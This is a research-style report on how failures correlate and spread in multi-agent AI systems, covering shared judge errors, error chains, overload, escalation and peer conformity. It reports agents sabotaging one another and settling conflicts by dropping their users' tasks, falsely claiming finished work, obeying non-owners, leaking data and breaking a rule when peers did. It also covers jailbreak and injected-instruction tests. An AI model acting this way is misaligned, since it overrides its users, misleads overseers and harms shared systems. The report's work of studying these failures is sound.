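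One sorting agent was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past cases. Neither was a language model. Both learned from the same records and used the same 30 features, so their errors were likely to overlap somewhat. On hospital data, they were wrong together only 1.30 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The study shows how escalating cases when agents disagree can fail, but it gives little evidence of how often language models would fail this way.

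McDonnell and colleagues also argue that the problem gets worse as agents improve, but their evidence is weak. A larger random forest raised φ from 0.584 to 0.612 on the network data, but the increase on the hospital data, from 0.279 to 0.283, was within the margin of error.

All nine language models on Kohli's panel of judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than majority votes overall (91 per cent right, compared with 72 per cent), but nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99 per cent of the items on which they all agreed.

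Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or new situations. But in Kohli's data, the majority verdict was wrong on about 250 of the 681 items where the panel was not unanimous, so a human reviewer with limited time would still find far more errors by starting with those items. Also checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would show how often the whole panel is wrong together.

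The judges in that panel voted separately, so their agreement came from the models themselves. Reid and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from what happens when agents adopt each other's opinions during a discussion, which can produce false agreement even among dissimilar models.

### Instances of the same model

Overlap is greatest when the agents are copies of one model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks, with one agent handing work to the other. A fixed program scored the results, so no AI judge could introduce shared errors. With two instances of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures (φ) was 0.916. Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But replacing one instance with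 a different model significantly reduced the correlation in all six comparisons, so using the same model clearly contributed.

Instances can also make the same choices when there is no single correct answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

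Two agents choosing the same name is usually harmless. Making the same choice is more serious in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. A tester could discover that agents make the same choices by running one agent many times in the same situation, but would have to run the agents together to see what happens when they all act on those choices at once.

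The agents in these experiments ran on the same model and had similar instructions. Anthropic didn't compare them with groups of people doing the same tasks. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than humans would in the same situation.

### Are wrong answers a guide to unsafe actions?

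A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but an agent can do something harmful even when it understands the situation, for instance because its training to refuse has a gap. Each developer decides what its models should refuse, so models with very similar knowledge could have different safety failures. Their failures could also be similar if developers use the same training methods and overlook the same situations.

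Few studies have measured whether models from different developers fail on the same safety tests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures. It tested seven openly available models on 6,000 prompts: three from Google's Gemma family, two from Meta's Llama and two from Alibaba's Qwen. A model failed if it went along with a malicious request. Failure rates ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 per cent, and at least one model failed on 509 of the prompts.

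| Models that failed | Prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one | 509 |
| Exactly one | 159 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All three Gemma models and no others | 43 |

Mishra and colleagues emphasize how much the outcome depends on the model, since only 3.5 per cent of the 509 prompts that defeated at least one model defeated all seven. But 350 of them, more than two thirds, defeated at least two. If the seven models had failed independently at the same rates, about 1,370 prompts would have defeated at least one model and practically none would have defeated all seven. Nearly half of all the prompts tested were harmless, which concentrates failures on the rest. But even if every failure fell on the roughly 3,200 malicious prompts, independence would predict that about 1,250 of them defeated at least one model.

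So safety failures overlapped, but a different model would often have refused a request that the first one accepted. The results also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to safety failures. The larger Llama and Qwen models failed less often than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model had the highest failure rate of any model. These were fairly small models answering single prompts, and another language model judged most of the responses, so the numbers may not apply to more capable agents that use tools.

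Two other studies are less informative about whether models fail on the same cases. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compares how often attacks succeed against different models in five categories of harm. With only five success rates per model, even a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.99, so the paper treats its correlations as exploratory. Attacks can also succeed equally often against two models within a category, but on different requests. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) scores dangerous medical answers separately from other wrong ones, but it counts a "synchronized failure" whenever three models choose the same wrong option, whether or not that option is dangerous.

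Developers often install several filters and other protections around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that the security literature on language models recommends this layering, but that no study in it had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs. Attacks that succeed against one model can also work against others, so it isn't safe to assume that failures under attack are independent.

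### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models usually helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent. *SynthAVE* tested a panel of 21 judges labelling product data and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine judges from the same family would be worth 1.7 independent ones, and nine from different families would be worth 2.4. At the latter correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about three independent ones.

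*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed together less often than programs by the same model, while changing the instructions had a negligible effect. But majority voting produced less than half the improvement it would have if failures were independent, and no combination of models did better than the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors.

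Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of the same group of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, they would choose the same people and 75 per cent would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models can therefore remove much of the overlap and still leave a lot, though perfect independence isn't necessarily the goal, since some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

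If the models already differ, using different vendors may do little more to reduce shared failures. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, replacing an instance with a different model reduced shared failures, but also changing the vendor brought no significant further reduction. That result doesn't rule out a vendor effect, and the lower correlation between model families in *SynthAVE* suggests that there sometimes is one.

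Choosing an agent that works in a completely different way doesn't guarantee that it will fail on different cases either. McDonnell and colleagues replaced the agent that looked up past cases with another type of classifier. On the network data, φ fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and the system underestimated fewer threats. But on the hospital data, φ rose from 0.28 to 0.70 and the share of underestimates increased by 3.1 percentage points.

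Adding people or fixed rules may increase diversity more than adding another model does. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. Pairs with one human-written and one model-written program avoided joint failures better than pairs from either source alone. On one programming task, these mixed pairs improved reliability about twice as much as pairs written entirely by models. Gradient Institute recommends including human review and rule-based checks. For a purchasing team, a simple program could compare the bank account number on each invoice with the one on file. A forgery convincing enough to fool every language model would not affect that comparison.

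Diversity can be worth some loss of accuracy. If the first agent misses 5 per cent of forgeries, a back-up that also misses 5 per cent leaves 3.1 per cent undetected when φ is 0.6. A weaker back-up that misses 20 per cent leaves 1 per cent undetected if its failures are independent, and 2.7 per cent if φ is 0.2. The weaker agent may raise more false alarms. In a chain, where every agent has to succeed, its lower accuracy would be a disadvantage.

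A company should therefore choose back-up models by measuring how often models fail together on its own cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes, because an update can make two models more alike even if both become more accurate.

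## When do small, tolerable faults add up to a serious failure?

A system of agents that rarely make the same mistakes can still be unreliable, because the connections between the agents affect how much damage each mistake does. Small faults can grow into a serious failure in four ways.

| Route | How small faults grow | Example from a purchasing team |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | One agent passes on an error and later agents build on it | The budget agent treats an estimate as a firm price |
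| Accumulation | Many separate harms sum | 200 agents each place 500 orders a month and overpay by €3 on each, which costs €300,000 |
| Overload | Modest demands together exceed the capacity of something the agents share | Thirty agents each send two doubtful orders a day to a reviewer who can check forty |
| Escalation | Agents react to each other, and each reaction provokes a stronger one | Two agents keep cancelling each other's orders and placing larger ones |

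### How errors build up along a chain

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a single error spoils the task, it completes a 50-step task 60.5 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), assuming the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, the success rate could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent (the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds).

Small faults can still add up when the work is split among agents that run in parallel. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks don't duplicate each other's work, so the result is right only if every part is right.

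However, this calculation ignores repair. A later agent may notice that a price is wrong and correct it. Let s be the probability that a step introduces an error into correct work, and c the probability that it repairs an existing error. If a share e of runs contains an error before a step, the share afterwards is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

The error rate stops changing when repairs balance new errors, which happens at

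e = s/(s + c).

If each step introduces an error into 2 per cent of error-free runs and repairs 10 per cent of runs with an error, the share of runs containing an error settles at 16.7 per cent. If each step repairs 50 per cent, the share settles at 3.8 per cent. Without repair, 63.6 per cent of runs would contain an error after 50 steps.

The rate takes many steps to settle. With 10 per cent repair, it is 7.9 per cent after five steps and 15.4 per cent after twenty, so a short test can make a long chain look better than it is.

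The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to repair. If the agents run on similar models, they may all overlook the same errors. Suppose that half of the new errors, 1 per cent per step, cannot be detected by any agent in the chain. After 50 steps, those errors alone will spoil 39.5 per cent of runs, however well the agents repair the rest. Other errors cannot be repaired because an agent has already acted on them, for example by sending money to the wrong account.

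Faults are easier to repair in some kinds of work than in others. Reid and colleagues note that programming errors surface quickly because a computer can check the output, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. But even in software, faults can be hard to trace. Shah, Morovati and colleagues analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026). The most common root cause, at 28 per cent, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected. Weak error handling and sparse logs often made simple coding mistakes difficult to diagnose.

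### Do later agents repair earlier mistakes?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured errors at each stage of a three-agent chain. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result and could change it. The 673 questions covered programming (PythonIO), logic (LogiQA) and standardised exams (AGIEval). Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

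The table compares two chains that both started with GPT-4o. The planner's error rate is pooled across them.

| Questions | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in all three roles | Final answer wrong, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| PythonIO | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| LogiQA | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |

When GPT-4o reviewed its own work, the chain removed nearly half of the errors on exam questions but made no net improvement on the other two sets. Claude and Gemini removed many more errors. They were also more accurate than GPT-4o on most of the questions, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of using different models from that of using better ones. But three instances of Gemini, the most accurate model, also corrected few errors. On LogiQA, for example, their error rate fell only from 15.2 to 14.8 per cent.

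Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, because its error rate best predicts whether the chain fails. His results also show how much damage the last agent can do. In a simpler chain, where each agent just passed an answer to the next, accuracy on PythonIO depended almost entirely on which model came last. Chains ending in Gemini scored 99 per cent, those ending in GPT-4o 72 or 73 per cent, and those ending in Claude 61 to 64 per cent. Putting Gemini first didn't help if GPT-4o could overwrite its answer.

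Barrak also found higher accuracy with a more structured handover, in one case 98 per cent instead of 61 for three instances of Claude on PythonIO. Most of that gain probably didn't come from the handover, because in the structured version Claude was already right on 96 per cent of the questions as planner, before it had handed anything over. Claude scored only 54 per cent when tested alone, and a difference in the instructions or the answer format could explain that gap.

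The questions were multiple-choice with known answers, and the models are now old. In ordinary use, agents produce longer work that can be partly wrong, and nobody has an answer key to show where an error began.

### Does the structure of the team matter?

A much larger estimate of how errors grow comes from a study by Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, holding the tools and the total computing budget constant:

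- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and reviews it.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other.

The study reported that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. Google Research's summary for a wider audience, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

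The single agents in the Google study failed on 53 per cent of tasks, so independent teams could fail at most 1.9 times as often, not 17 times, even if they failed every task. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a more general limit. If n agents work on separate parts, make errors independently at the same rate, and any error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Most teams in the Google study had no more than four agents, so under these conditions they would fail at most four times as often.

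A revised version of the study, which grew from 180 to 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, distinguishes two measures. The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. The ratio of failure rates is much smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3. It can also be calculated from the average success rates across all six benchmarks:

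| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Amplification estimated from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

By this measure, independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than single agents, while the other teams failed about as often as single agents. In the revised analysis, the amplification estimated from logs didn't significantly predict performance after accounting for the other measures (p = 0.658). This is only weak evidence that the spread of errors doesn't matter, because the analysis used a single amplification value for each kind of team, whatever the task.

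Teams whose agents reviewed or debated each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6 per cent more. But coordination also introduced errors. Hybrid teams misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of shared information at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

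The effect of using a team depended on the task. Centralised teams scored 81 per cent higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects of a company in parallel. On a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower. A single agent could craft a wall in three moves, but a team divided the job into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and used up its computing budget on messages. Some of this loss therefore came from each agent having less computing left, rather than from errors passed between agents.

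The study's formula for predicting performance also warrants caution. It explained 51 per cent of the variation in performance in the original version, but only 37 per cent after Kim, Gu and colleagues added two benchmarks. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* criticises the formula for not separating the effect of team structure from that of task size.

### When do small harms accumulate?

Errors in separate tasks add up quickly if they all go in the same direction. If 200 agents place 100,000 orders a month between them and overpay by €3 on each, the overpayments total €300,000 a month. If the errors were instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €30, overpayments and underpayments would largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the monthly total would be only €30 × √100,000, or about €9,500.

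If the errors on any two orders had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the monthly total would rise from €9,500 to about €300,000. A tester who looked at a few hundred orders would hardly notice such a weak correlation. A limit on overpayment per order wouldn't catch it either, so the company would have to monitor the monthly total.

The effects of different kinds of fault don't simply add together. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and similar uses. They ran each task with no hazards, with one hazard at a time, and with all applicable hazards at once. They tested each agent alone, but other agents could create the same hazards in a multi-agent system.

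| Hazard | Average share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 37.7% |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 62.8% |
| A message asks the agent to change something in an app outside the task | 53.6% |
| An app returns an error without saying whether the action went through | 56.6% |
| All together | 31.3% |

Tested separately, the four hazards lowered the average pass rate by amounts that sum to 67.3 percentage points, but together they lowered it by only 38.2. One reason is that a task can fail only once, even if several hazards would each have made it fail. If the hazards had acted independently, the average pass rate would have been about 21 per cent, so the observed 31.3 per cent suggests that they often make the same tasks fail. Some models did better with all the hazards than with one alone. Claude Fable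 5.1 passed 45.6 per cent of tasks when the only hazard was someone else asking for a change, but 56.0 per cent when it faced every hazard. Perhaps several odd messages together made it more cautious, although the experiment didn't test this.

Testing the hazards one at a time would have missed some failures. Of the failures that Lia and Dipta flagged in runs with combined hazards, 18.9 per cent appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. They describe this as an upper bound because they couldn't always observe what had happened. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a few of these failures might have appeared with more single-hazard runs.

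The hazards also made agents' reports less reliable. Agents claimed success on an unfinished task, or claimed an action they had never taken, in 61.4 per cent of runs, up from 27.4 per cent. In a chain, the next agent would receive that false report and might not check it.

### When agents overload something they share

Adding agents may cause little trouble until demand approaches the system's capacity, and then a few more overload it and make it unusable. Suppose a server handles 100 requests per second on average and each agent sends nine per second. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time to complete a request is 1/(capacity − demand) seconds. With ten agents, that is a tenth of a second, so a test at that size would give hardly any warning of the overload. With eleven, it is a full second. With twelve, demand exceeds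 capacity and the queue grows by eight requests every second.

Anthropic found an extreme case when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that sent requests 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Retrying quickly is reasonable for a single agent, but when every agent does it, hardly any jobs get through. Anthropic gives figures only for this run, so they don't show how often overload happens or how bad it usually is. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says the results would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

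Human reviewers can be overloaded too. If thirty agents each send two doubtful orders a day to a reviewer who can check forty, twenty orders a day go unchecked, even though every agent correctly asked for help. If the company then approves those orders automatically, fewer errors get repaired and the chains become less reliable.

### When agents react to each other

Escalation depends on how strongly agents respond. Suppose each reaction is g times as strong as the one before. If g is 0.5, the reactions soon die out, and together with the original disturbance they add up to only twice its size. If g is 1.2, the tenth reaction is about six times as strong as the original disturbance. When two agents with different factors take turns, the conflict grows if the product of their factors is greater than 1. If an agent with a factor of 1.5 is paired with one whose factor is 0.5, the conflict dies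 out (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), but two agents with a factor of 1.5 will more than double it with each full exchange. Because the outcome depends on both agents, testing one alone can't show whether a conflict will escalate.

Anthropic studied escalation by giving three instances of the same model incompatible tasks on a shared machine. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic, which had already observed similar behaviour in real use, ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each of several Claude models.

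Three agents each received an ordinary programming task, and they came into conflict only because someone had assigned all three tasks at once. Each agent soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their work. The agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's.

How the conflicts ended depended on the model:

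- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force, with one agent locking out the others, or were never settled.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most episodes were settled within two hours.
- With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out and then reversed it.

When agents reached a truce, they often removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. That stopped the damage, but no human had decided which task should take priority.

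Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but Anthropic notes that its more capable models could also take forceful action more quickly and often locked out other agents before reaching a settlement. The high truce rate therefore doesn't mean that more capable models are always safer in a conflict. All the agents in an episode ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen between models from different developers.

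### Failures in a live laboratory

Each experiment described so far isolates one way faults grow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead looked for whatever might go wrong in a more realistic setting. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had long-term memory, email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord, and that could run commands on a computer. The researchers made both harmless requests and deliberate attempts to cause trouble.

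The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used resources without limit and picked up unsafe practices from other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it hadn't, the same kind of false report that Lia and Dipta measured.

The cases show that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how often. The researchers selected the cases as representative examples, and some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail. They describe the paper as exploratory and also report some attempts that didn't work. A tester could use the paper as a list of failures to look for, but would need a count of all comparable interactions to estimate a failure rate.

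### What error rate is tolerable?

A developer or regulator might set a limit on how often a single agent may fail, for example 1 per cent per step. But whether that limit is adequate depends on the system the agent joins. Suppose a company wants at most 5 per cent of runs to end with an error after 50 steps:

| Share of existing errors repaired at each step | Final error rate if each step adds 1% | Highest rate of new errors that meets the 5% target |
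|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The 1 per cent limit is ten times too lax without repair. With 50 per cent repair it is stricter than necessary, so the company might reject a cheaper agent that is good enough.

The number of links between agents matters too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads when agents repeatedly exchange messages. Let β be the probability that an agent picks up an error from one linked agent in a round, and δ the probability that an agent with the error corrects it. If every agent is linked to k others, an error that starts with a few agents grows when

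βk > δ.

For example, when β is 5 per cent and δ is 30 per cent, the number of agents with an error falls by about a tenth each round if every agent has four links, because 4 × 5 per cent is less than 30 per cent. If the same agents have eight links each, the number grows by about a tenth each round, because 8 × 5 per cent is more than 30 per cent. The condition applies only at the start, while few agents have the error, and networks with uneven links need a more general measure of connectivity in place of k.

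Adding agents can also cause problems that a smaller test doesn't show. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. With 80 agents, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged only a small share, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the agents in each group stayed out of each other's files.

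A company can't assume that better models will repair more errors either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models give more persuasive reasons for their answers, so other agents defer to them and correct almost nothing. Anthropic's truces suggest the opposite, at least for conflicts, since its newer models settled far more of them. The company therefore has to measure the repair rate with the models it will use, on the kind of work it will give them.

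Testers can measure how faults build up by giving each agent inputs with known errors and recording whether it corrects them, passes them on or makes them worse. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses these measurements, along with a map of how the agents are connected, to predict how strongly errors will spread. In its experiments, the method identified which systems spread errors more strongly than others. That would help a developer choose between designs, but a tester would still have to run the whole system to check whether its final error rate is within a set limit.

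## Can one agent lead another to drop its rules or accept a falsehood?

Agents can change each other's behaviour as well as pass on errors. Suppose the payment agent in a purchasing team is told never to pay a supplier that the vetting agent hasn't checked. It follows this rule when tested alone. But when it reads on the team's message board that three other agents have started skipping the check to save time, it skips the check too. Or it reads a false message that a supplier passed the check last month, and it pays. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, but their strength varies greatly between models.

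### Why agents rely on each other

A language model receives the operator's instructions, a teammate's message and the contents of a shared file as text in the same input, and it has to judge how far to rely on each. Anthropic notes that agents have had little exposure to senders who want to exploit them, because most applications test only how well they carry out a user's request.

An agent may therefore accept a claim simply because it arrived. It may also conform, moving towards what the other agents say or do. If the others break a rule without consequences, the agent may treat that as a sign that the rule no longer applies. Once a claim is in a shared file or the agent's own memory, there may be no record of who first made it or how sure they were.

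Following others is often reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent is 95 per cent sure of the first. Three other agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, all choose the second. If everyone's errors are independent, the three votes favour the second answer by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. That outweighs the agent's own odds of 19 to 1 for the first, so it should switch. But if the three agents are copies that always answer alike, their agreement counts only once, at 4 to 1, and the agent should keep its answer. The agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell from them how much weight to give the agreement.

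### How often do models give in to a wrong majority?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question after hearing everyone else in the room give it. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted his experiment for four families of small open models. The researchers repeated factual questions that a model had answered correctly, this time after up to nine invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. Every model conformed on some questions, and did so more often as the number of participants grew. The researchers also tested one model with participants who gave random wrong answers. Its accuracy hardly fell, so the drop in accuracy came from the participants' agreement and not from the conversation itself.

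Models conformed most on questions where they had been unsure. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. Peers therefore do the most damage where the agent is already least reliable, and a test of easy questions will underestimate their influence. Peers were more persuasive when their wording was confident. Hesitant wording made them less persuasive to Gemma2 and Llama-3 but more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen2.

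Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models, some of them much larger, on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which required reasoning. Six scripted agents answered before the model did. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong in company. Weng and colleagues measured it in three situations:

| Model | Others give a wrong answer | Others were right before, now wrong | Others were wrong before, now right |
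|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The last column measures something close to the opposite of conformity. The model could answer the question correctly by itself, and the other agents now gave the same answer, but the model often chose a different one because the others had been wrong in earlier rounds. On average, these models lost more correct answers by wrongly distrusting the other agents than by wrongly trusting them.

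Larger models were more independent. The share of correct answers that a model kept both with agents it trusted and with agents it distrusted rose from 19.6 per cent for the smallest Qwen2 model in the study to 57.6 per cent for the largest.

Some measures that made one model conform less made another conform more. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma2 and Llama-3 were much less likely to conform when an extra participant gave a different wrong answer, apparently because it broke the unanimity. But when one of the six agents dissented in the experiment by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2-72B followed the previously reliable majority more often, about 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. When the reliable agents turned out to be wrong, asking a model to double-check its answer cut the conformity rate of Llama3-70B from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent but raised that of Qwen2-72B from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

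Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain the answers they had changed. Llama3-70B's explanations mentioned its peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did in only 7 of 260. Testers therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation to tell whether its peers influenced it.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and in the experiments they saw the other answers before giving their own. An agent that has to record its answer first would have less opportunity to conform. The questions also tested knowledge and reasoning, and a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure won't necessarily drop a rule.

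### Do agents break a rule when others do?

The security company Check Point tested this in an experiment it made public in October 2026, which Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. Check Point placed one agent in a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten scripted teammates. Check Point ran each version hundreds of times and counted how often the agent opened the folder.

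| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| Nothing to encourage it (first series) | 33% |
| Argued for opening it, in three different ways | 9%, 11% and 17% |
| One promised to obey, then opened it | 48% |
| None changed course (main series) | 44% |
| Four changed course | 74% |
| Eight changed course | 98% |

When teammates argued that the agent should open the folder, it defended the rule more firmly. But when teammates first agreed to the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, the agent usually opened it too, although nobody had asked it to. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones.

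Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, whereas arguing for a violation from the start is easy to recognise as pressure. The teammates' reports did contain information, since they showed that the folder opened and nothing bad had followed. In the few cases where the agent explained itself, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. It may therefore have concluded that the rule no longer applied, rather than knowingly broken it. If so, a reliable way to look up the current rules might prevent some of these violations. Permissions enforced outside the model, which Laurmaa recommends, would prevent them under either explanation.

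The Check Point agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its behaviour, and it never named a teammate as a reason. In about 90 per cent of those cases, it gave no explanation. Anyone who read only its log would find an unexplained violation, because the cause was in other agents' messages. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, one agent wrote that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

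Check Point tested a single model, which Laurmaa does not name, and the company sells a product for blocking such actions. It also tuned the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which left the rate a lot of room to move. The effect could be quite different for an agent that rarely breaks rules. Eight changes of course multiplied the odds of a violation by about 62. If the same effects held for an agent that normally breaks the rule in 1 per cent of runs, eight changes of course would raise the rate to 39 per cent and four would raise it to only 3.5 per cent, but nobody has shown that they hold. The experiment is good evidence that the number of teammates who changed course mattered, since nothing else differed between the runs in the main series, but it is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would follow their teammates.

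Simulations with unscripted agents provide weaker evidence. Emergence AI, a startup, built five virtual worlds with ten agents in each. The agents could steal and use violence but were forbidden to. According to Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), Claude agents stayed peaceful among themselves but intimidated others and stole when they shared a world with other models. Agents in one world influence each other, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate trials.

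A group of agents that changes its position under pressure may not change back when the pressure stops. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents that each held acceptable positions when questioned alone. The researchers added agents that stubbornly defended the opposite position. Once the stubborn agents made up a large enough share of the group, the others adopted their position and kept it after the manipulation ended, because each agent saw the others still holding it. Removing the stubborn agents would therefore not be enough to restore such a group, and questioning the remaining members one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

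### Why more scepticism isn't a solution

Two tests by Anthropic suggest that making agents more suspicious would solve one problem but worsen another.

In the first test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic didn't warn the agent that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one kept contradicting the others. Newer models generally did better. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

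In the second test, groups of four agents had to listen to what individual members knew in order to choose correctly between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right majority decision in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people often don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others agree.

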